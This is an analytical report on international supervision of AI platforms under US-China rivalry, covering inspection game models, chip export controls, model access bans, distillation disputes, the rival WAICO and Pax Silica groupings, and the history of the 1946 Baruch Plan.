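# International supervision of AI platforms and great-power rivalry

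## What international supervision of AI means and why rivalry makes it hard

International supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a body answerable to several states sets rules for the technology, checks that states and companies follow them, issues licences for it, or owns it. No international body today inspects, licenses or owns the most capable AI systems. Interest in creating one has grown because those systems have military as well as commercial value, and because the two leading states in building them, the United States and China, are rivals. Great-power rivalry, the competition for security and influence among the strongest states, gives each government reasons both to want supervision and to refuse it.

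### What there is to supervise

An AI platform is a capable AI model together with the chips, data centres and online services through which others use it. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, is a chat service that depends on a trained model and on buildings full of specialised processors. An inspector can visit a data centre and count its chips, but the model is harder for outsiders to track because it is a file that a thief or an employee can copy.

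Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, Gan (2026) lists three uses that compete for a laboratory's chips: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. According to the blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, estimates that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025.

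General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of task, and frontier models are the most capable of them at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise treats frontier AI as the most capable subset of general-purpose AI. However, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions: some compare a model with the best of its day, some also require that it could pose severe risks to public safety, and some governments set a FLOP threshold. The choice of definition would determine whom a supervisor oversees. A FLOP threshold is easy to check but goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less compute. A definition based on ability tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to measure that ability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by ability and rejects fixed thresholds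 because the frontier keeps moving.

AI is also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. So is nuclear technology, and much of the thinking about AI supervision starts from that similarity. But nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI spreads through the whole economy, as Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, based on a review of 43 works. Banning frontier models would therefore affect hospitals and banks in a way that banning warheads would not.

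### Four degrees of supervision

Proposals for supervision differ mostly in how much power they would take from states. This report distinguishes four degrees.

| Degree | What the international body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Writes common rules or tests, which states apply themselves | The AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states |
| Inspection | Checks on the spot, or through monitoring data, that states keep to a limit | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons |
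| Licensing | Grants or refuses permission before a developer acts | A proposed rule that a company obtain a permit before it trains a model above a set amount of compute |
| International ownership | Owns and runs the dangerous facilities itself | The Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed proposal for an international monopoly of dangerous nuclear activities |

The forms of supervision that would restrain a rival most are the hardest for it to accept. Shared standards require the least. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating frontier models while preserving national sovereignty, but a state that ignored such a framework would lose little. Inspection requires a government to let outsiders into sites that it may regard as military secrets. Licensing would give those outsiders a veto over the pace of its industry, and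 international ownership would require the leading state to give up its lead altogether.

### Two aims

Advocates of supervision often merge two aims. One is to keep states from using AI against each other in war, cyberattacks or coercion. The other is to keep a race between states from making AI unsafe, because developers who fear falling behind skip tests and release systems they cannot control.

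A measure can limit the military use of AI without making its development safer, or the reverse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that several states have given assurances about keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. These assurances restrain one use of AI but leave every laboratory free to train its next model as hastily as it likes. Joint safety research makes accidents less likely on both sides, but it also gives each government more dependable software for its weapons. A pause in training would slow the race, but the leading state would keep its existing models and could still use them against its rival. Writers on safety sometimes consider only the safety of development. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, for example, acknowledges the importance of military AI and then sets it aside.

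### The security dilemma as a game

The United States and China could end up in an AI race even if neither wants to attack the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why with the example of warships. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid a foreign coast and cut off a rival's trade. In a security dilemma like this, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. AI fits this pattern because a model trained to find security holes in a state's own networks can also find them in its rival's.

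The logic can be stated exactly as a small game in which two states each either hold back or race. Each pair of numbers shows how good an outcome is, first for this state and then for the other.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **This state races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other state holds back, racing brings 4 instead of 3. If the other state races, racing brings 1 instead of 0. Racing is better in both cases, so a state doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. States race both to gain the 4 and to avoid the 0, and these two motives call for different remedies.

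Inspection works on the temptation. Suppose that both states promise to hold back, that inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *p*, and that the racer then suffers a loss *L*. On average a secret racer now gets 4 − *pL*, against 3 for keeping the promise. Keeping it is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4 − *pL*, that is, when *pL* ≥ 1.

With *L* = 2, *p* must be at least one half. With *L* = 4, a one-in-four chance of discovery is enough, and if *L* is below 1, even perfect inspection fails to deter cheating. The loss need not be a fine or a sanction. In Gan's model, the rival simply resumes its own programme. In the game above, that would cut the cheat's payoff from 4 to 1, so *L* would be 3 and the required *p* one third. Gan uses different payoffs and gets about 32 percent.

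This condition is enough only for a state that already trusts its rival. Let *q* be the probability the state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back then has an average payoff of 3*q*, since it brings nothing if the rival is racing. Suppose the loss falls only on a state that races while its rival keeps the promise. Racing then has an average payoff of 4 − *pL* if the rival holds back and 1 if it races, so holding back is at least as good when *pLq* ≥ 1. With *L* = 2 and *p* at one half, the state must be certain that its rival is holding back. If *p* rises to three quarters, holding back is at least as good as long as the state puts the chance that its rival is cheating at no more than one in three.

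Warning reduces a state's fear of being cheated. A state that discovers the rival's race early enough to restart its own gets 1 instead of 0, the same as if it had raced from the beginning. If such warning were certain to come in time, *pL* ≥ 1 would be enough whatever the state believed about its rival. Jervis made the general point that a state able to survive being cheated can wait and see. But an inspection system good enough to deter cheating may still be too unreliable to warn of it. At Gan's 32 percent, a rival that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 times in 100.

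In Gan's model, the longer a pause in AI development lasts, the less time there is to respond to a secret programme. Gan imagines a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After two years of honest pausing, the follower needs only 5.7 months, although the visible gap has not changed. The shorter response time requires more inspection, and in Gan's main example the cost of inspection exceeds what the states gain from the agreement after month 18.9. Halving the cost moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the first day. Deterrence is harder still between closely matched rivals. A follower with as much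 compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates deserve little weight. The direction of the effect deserves more weight because it follows from compute growing while capability stays constant. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets a state exposes to inspectors, which may be the larger loss.

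A third remedy is to make defecting less valuable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification, in which the parties to an agreement check compliance, does this by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. In the game, this would bring the payoff of 4 closer to 3, so a weaker inspectorate would be enough.

Scholars disagree about how often such remedies can work. Jervis expected cooperation to become more likely as its gains rise, as being cheated does less harm, and as states break one large bargain into a series of small ones. But *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) argues that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete.

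### Where the two-state game misleads

The game has only two players, although more states are involved in AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, defend this simplification because chips and talent are so concentrated, but they expect that additional players would leave less room for a pause. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, criticizes Western policymakers who look only at Washington and Beijing for overlooking the many forums in which states already cooperate on AI. Rival blocs are also forming around the United States and China. The Graduate Institute in Geneva describes a US-led coalition, Pax Silica, that makes access to compute depend on political alignment, and a new China-led cooperation body aimed at the Global South.

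Private companies build most AI systems, but the game leaves them out. A company weighs market share and investors as well as national security, and it may hide information from its government that the government has promised to report. Governments don't act as single decision-makers either. Roussel and colleagues point to the four-year presidential cycle in the United States, which rewards decisions that bring quick results even when the country would do better to wait.

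Nobody knows the payoffs, and Gan admits that no evidence guides the model's values for survival and strategic control. Much depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone, which presumes that a lead in AI turns into lasting power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states value capability relative to their opponent above safety, so any state that pauses alone loses at once. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who doubt that a lead would last, some because countermeasures would blunt it and others because spies would steal the technology. If they are right and racing alone is worth less than the 3 for mutual restraint, a state would gain nothing by racing while its rival holds back, but it might still race for fear that its rival will.

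Each side may also misread the other's intentions. Jervis observed that a government sure of its own peaceful intentions tends to take a rival's arming as proof of aggression. Rendall and colleagues think something similar is happening now. They find it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and they say much of the lobbying behind the American story of a race comes from the technology industry. However, Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has used it to argue against a pause. A company's roadmap is weaker evidence than a government programme would be. Even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Washington acts on the belief that it is.

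### The danger to the racer

In the game, racing hurts a player only because the rival also races. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing also endangers the racer in three ways. The racer may be overtaken. It may provoke a war, because a rival that expects to fall permanently behind has a motive to strike first. And it may lose control of its own AI, because a hurried developer has less time to make sure that a very capable system pursues the intended goals.

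Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the third danger. He argued in 2024 that the United States should build a commanding lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China neither attacking first nor refusing the terms afterwards, and on the American government actually slowing down once it is ahead.

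Roussel and colleagues estimate how bad losing control of AI would have to be, compared with the value of winning safely, before a state prefers pausing to racing. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which would ruin both sides. They give results for two evenly matched states in a race where the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that the technology is possible. If ruin is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause too. If the loser keeps 30 percent of what the winner gets, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, and in practice states' choices depend on the risk that officials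 believe in.

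## How AI serves the rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China are racing to build stronger models, and each controls things that the other's AI developers need. Washington decides who may buy the most advanced chips, and American companies decide who may use most of the strongest models. China dominates the supply of several critical minerals used in electronics, and its developers publish capable models that companies around the world have adopted. In 2026 both governments used these dependencies as leverage or threatened to. Any international supervisor would therefore deal with states that already treat AI platforms as instruments of power.

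### Chips and rented computing

Washington began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, a requirement that still stood in 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026). Many Chinese developers then rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had advised that a company supplying computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside the controls, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented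 data centres abroad to provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a US licence if they know the centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 16,000 TPP, so the limit equals about 750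 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Even at full speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations of a training run on the scale of the largest in 2025. The rule therefore also restricts much smaller projects.

The controls also apply after a chip is sold. A foreign operator that already owns American chips needs permission before it starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese-owned company. Operators that were doing so before the rule need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Suppliers must keep records showing that data centres have checked who owns their customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need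 a licence too, because the US government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from there to China. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report each month what they shipped and where. An international inspectorate would need much the same records, but these go only to the US government.

American policy has been inconsistent. BIS had loosened the controls in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. On the day BIS released the remote-access rule, President Trump still called selling less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the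 writing of the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy at the council under President Biden, attributed the rule to a scandal that had just led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had lobbied for a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS issued the rule without a new law.

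The rule is likely to hurt some Chinese developers more than others. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas providers. One source said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in deciding whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the American controls will lose much of their force. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic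 hardware. Shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent the day after the rule's release.

Beijing regards the US chip restrictions as an abuse of security policy. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the new rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* in the state-run Global Times. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, the newspaper reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. China's strongest countermeasure would be withholding critical minerals. According to The Business Times, the two countries had a tacit bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. American officials were already complaining that shipments of rare-earth magnets were too small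 and too slow.

Chip controls could make international supervision easier or harder. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs the most monitoring, so keeping China short of chips would give its rivals longer to respond to a secret programme. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for keeping the chip restrictions but also held that slowing AI worldwide would require China's help, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Chinese objection has some force, because a government that expects its rival to hold it back for good has little reason to accept limits on its own AI. Rendall and colleagues also count that expectation among the motives for striking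 first.

### Access to American models

A company that offers its model only through its own servers can refuse a customer at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from China and other unsupported regions, wherever they operate, because some had gained access through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and such customers could use the models to serve the military or to train competing systems. China's Commerce Ministry sees these "overly broad geographic restrictions" as an abuse of market dominance.

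In June 2026 the US government also cut off its allies when it ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend access to two of its top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. Researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic answered that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

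The order lasted less than three weeks, but it showed foreign governments that Washington could cut them off within hours, without a public process and for reasons unrelated to their conduct. *Fable's Return and Fallout* concludes that these governments now have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. Either response would increase the number of developers an international body would have to supervise.

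### Distillation

Chinese developers can also gain from American models without holding a copy of them. In distillation, a developer has a strong model answer many questions and then trains another model on the answers. The new model does not acquire all of the original's abilities, and training it still takes computing power. But the developer can reuse answers that took a lot of computing power to produce, which helps a company short of chips. Distillation is common worldwide and not illegal. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) says that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry.

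The dispute is over distillation without the permission of the teacher model's owner. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Anthropic competes with these companies, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. But a person familiar with Z.AI's plans told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship model. If that is right, Z.AI had been relying on the practice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects such safeguards mainly to slow the refinement of existing models, and limits on rented computing to slow the large training runs behind new ones.

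In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation. China's Commerce Ministry replied that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. On 9 September the ministry accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" and "seeking to monopolize computing power", according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry said American security agencies were using a normal industrial practice as a pretext to protect a handful of companies.

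The monopoly charge is partly fair. US policy does try to deny China the best chips and the computing power they provide, which preserves an American lead. But American developers compete hard with one another, and Washington still considers licences for some chip sales to China. The charge of double standards is weaker, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, while Anthropic forbids the kind of copying it complains of. There may be room for an agreement. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments. China's Commerce Ministry has also offered to discuss such matters in the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to hold.

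### Open-weight models

China exerts influence through AI mainly by giving models away. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its maker cannot withdraw it. The leading American models are mostly closed, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption with open and cheaper ones. *Tug-of-War*, from the blog AI Central, reports that Chinese models cost roughly 60 to 90 percent less than their top American equivalents. It also reports that their share of US companies' use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from about 11 percent before February 2026 to more than 30 percent. The blog links the rise to the June order against Anthropic, and one start-up did move all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the ban. But the comparison begins months before the order, and low prices could explain much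 of the change.

American politicians and companies disagree about how to respond to Chinese open-source AI models. In July 2026 CNA noted reports that Washington was considering banning or restricting foreign-made open-source models. That month 179 start-ups wrote to the White House asking it to preserve access to Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity signed an open letter defending open-weight development. According to AI Central, Amodei called for tighter restrictions, arguing that Chinese models could bring military superiority or help with biological and cyber attacks. In September Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States needed more open-source models of its own to counter China's, ABC News reported.

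Beijing presents open models as a public good that narrows the gap between rich and poor countries. They do give poorer states technology that neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off once copies are in use. Beijing's leverage therefore lies in future versions, which companies that have built products on a Chinese model will want. China may use that leverage. It is weighing restrictions on overseas access to some of its leading models, according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Any limit a supervisor places on an open-weight model has to take effect before release, because no licence or inspection can recall the copies afterwards.

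### Two rival groupings

Each power has also organised other states around its own approach to AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and Pax Silica differ in legal form and purpose.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | China | United States |
| Start | Agreement signed on 16 July 2026 | Launched in December 2025 |
| Size | 29 founding states | About two dozen signatories by August 2026 |
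| Some members | Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan | Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Kazakhstan |
| Form | Intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai | Non-binding declaration |
| Subject | AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards | Minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure |

WAICO's founders include ten African and twelve Asian states, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). The agreement commits the organisation to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua puts it in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The day after the signing, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and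 seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Setting rules and standards would place WAICO at the lowest degree of supervision, since none of its stated aims involves inspecting or licensing anyone.

The members of Pax Silica plan joint projects and export controls so that they depend less on adversaries for minerals, chips and models. The group does not supervise AI. It began with seven signatories and added ten in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, according to AI Central. That month, 35 governments signed a looser US statement on AI opportunities.

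The State Department then drafted a letter telling those 35 governments that they could not belong to both camps. Reuters saw the undated draft in August but could not establish when the department would send it or whether it would change the text first. The draft says that signing the Pax Silica declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not mention China, but under the plan a country that also joined the Chinese framework would lose its place in Pax Silica. China's embassy in Washington answered that such actions "will only stifle global AI advances".

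Kazakhstan is the only state known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June, hoping for investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Three weeks later its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The two memberships do not formally conflict, since Pax Silica deals with supply chains and WAICO with rules. Kazakhstan also has bargaining power, because Washington wants its critical minerals and would risk losing them by expelling it from Pax Silica.

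India has sided with the United States so far but wants to keep its options open. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026, and the Indian Council of World Affairs, a think tank, sees access to computing resources, investment and more geopolitical leverage as benefits of membership. But India also has economic and strategic ties with China and wants to help write global AI rules, so it would have less room for manoeuvre if the groupings became exclusive blocs, as the newspaper Financial Express points out. Brazil and Indonesia face a different pressure. Both are founding members of WAICO and now need American licences for advanced chips. Washington cites the risk that the chips will be diverted, and has applied the same requirement to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

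### Whether one power's organisation can be neutral

China's case for WAICO's neutrality rests first on its legal form. The agreement establishes an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Having its headquarters in Shanghai does not by itself give China control of WAICO, just as having its headquarters in New York does not make the United Nations an American agency. Chinese sponsorship can even help, because a new organisation needs funding and Beijing might open Chinese laboratories more readily to a body it helped to design. Much of WAICO's planned work also needs little neutrality, since a government that distrusts a technical standard can read it and reject it.

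The first objection to WAICO is that the United States, where most of the leading developers are, is not a member. WAICO has no authority over those developers, and Washington regards membership as a sign of divided loyalty. China is also a party to the disputes that WAICO would have to judge. In his speech after the signing, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, Beijing's usual complaint about the chip controls. Smaller members that depend on Chinese training, models or investment may hesitate to vote against China.

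Bias would do much more damage in an inspectorate than in a standards body. Suppose that a Chinese-backed inspectorate would catch a secret American training run half the time but a secret Chinese one only a tenth of the time, and that a country caught cheating loses 3 because its rival starts racing again. In the game of restraint and racing, a promise holds only if the chance of discovery times the loss is at least 1. The product is 1.5 for the United States and 0.3 for China, so the agreement would deter only the United States, which would therefore refuse to sign it. Even an honest inspectorate would fail if Washington believed it was biased. With an even chance of discovery, Washington would hold back only if it put the probability of Chinese restraint at two thirds or more, and it would not be that confident on the word of inspectors it distrusted. An inspectorate run by Pax Silica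 would face the same problem with Beijing.

Two partisan inspectorates might deter both sides, because each would search hard for the other side's violations. But each would need to enter the rival's data centres and would have a motive to exaggerate what it found there. Rival organisations can also coexist without checking each other, as the Soviet-led satellite organisation Intersputnik and the US-led Intelsat did.

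## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The Soviet Union, suspicious of a supervisor sponsored by its rival, refused, and by the end of the year the plan had no prospect of being adopted. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the episode as a rare moment when influential people in the leading state seriously considered giving up its monopoly.

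The plan grew out of a November 1945 declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada that no nation could keep a monopoly of the bomb and that no adequate defence against it existed. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission with 12 members to work out controls. The Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of a public power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and three company executives.

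### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain why they gave up the obvious scheme they had started with, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, which can go into a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a country meant to do with material it was entitled to own. A single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Few able scientists would want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon know less than the engineers they were watching. Rivalry made these problems worse, because a country that suspected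 its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start a secret programme itself.

Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and the related metal thorium can be made into explosive only by someone who already has uranium. Rich uranium deposits occur in few places. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and plant needed to make material for a bomb. Countries could keep research laboratories and power stations under the Authority's licence.

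Under a simple ban, an inspector who found a uranium mine would still have to show that the ore was going into weapons. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation whatever its purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". Ownership by the Authority would therefore require fewer inspectors, and the warning would come at the mine instead of the bomb factory, giving other countries more time to respond.

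The consultants also had to plan for breakout, in which a country leaves or breaks an agreement and gains a decisive advantage before others can respond. They wanted to spread the Authority's plants across several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. But this would place bomb-making capacity in countries that had none. The financier Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, estimated that a country could need several years to build a bomb from scratch but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants.

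Another weak point was the fuel for national power stations. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" it by mixing in another form of the same element that would make it useless for bombs. The report conceded that a skilled country could reverse the process with a large effort, and other scientists soon attacked the idea. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, denaturing has never worked as he hoped.

The consultants left open when the United States would give up its bombs. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee wrote that the plan did not require America to stop making them when negotiations began or when the Authority started operating. The committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. In the section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on the transition, the consultants argued that the American monopoly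 would end anyway and that international control would only hasten its end.

### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Baruch to present the plan largely because Congress and conservative opinion trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and made his own changes to the plan before addressing the UN commission on 14 June 1946.

Of his changes to the consultants' plan, Baruch stressed punishment most. According to an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation. They had left other countries to decide how to respond to a warning signal. Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for penalties fixed in advance and an end to the veto in atomic matters. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could block enforcement by the Security Council. Since the United States and its allies dominated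 the Council, the Soviet Union had the most to lose from ending the veto.

Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he made the order of the stages less favourable to Moscow. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey all the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits that Washington knew little about. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system, including its penalties, was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets in the first stage and then withdrawn without losing much.

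The idea that the United States should disarm last was older than Baruch's plan. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime science organiser, had already put the conversion of American bombs at the end of his plan of November 1945. When Secretary of State James Byrnes took a proposal to Moscow that December, he left out key passages on proceeding by stages, and an angry Truman made him restore them. Baruch told colleagues that two leading senators, Connally and Vandenberg, were "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages, according to the *Department of State Atomic Energy Files*. An American negotiator who offered to disarm early would probably have lost the support he needed at home.

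### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that kept the veto and reversed the Baruch Plan's order. His draft treaty banned the use, production and possession of atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months, according to the cable *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*. Within six months each government would pass its own laws against violations. States would consider how to check compliance only after the ban was in force, according to *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI.

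| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority controls them, but private companies may run them | States keep them |
| Punishment | Other countries decide after a warning | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | National laws, and Security Council action subject to veto |
| American bombs | Handed over last, on a date left open | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months |

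The sequence Gromyko proposed would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. At the end of July he told a closed meeting that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

The Soviet position then shifted a little. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. The historian David Holloway describes the cables between Stalin and Molotov in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but cautions that their close attention to the talks does not mean they thought an agreement possible or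 even desirable.

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that Gromyko again called the removal of the veto a breach of the UN Charter. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

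### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing one of its several causes would probably not have saved the plan. They also caution that historians know much more about American decisions than about Soviet ones.

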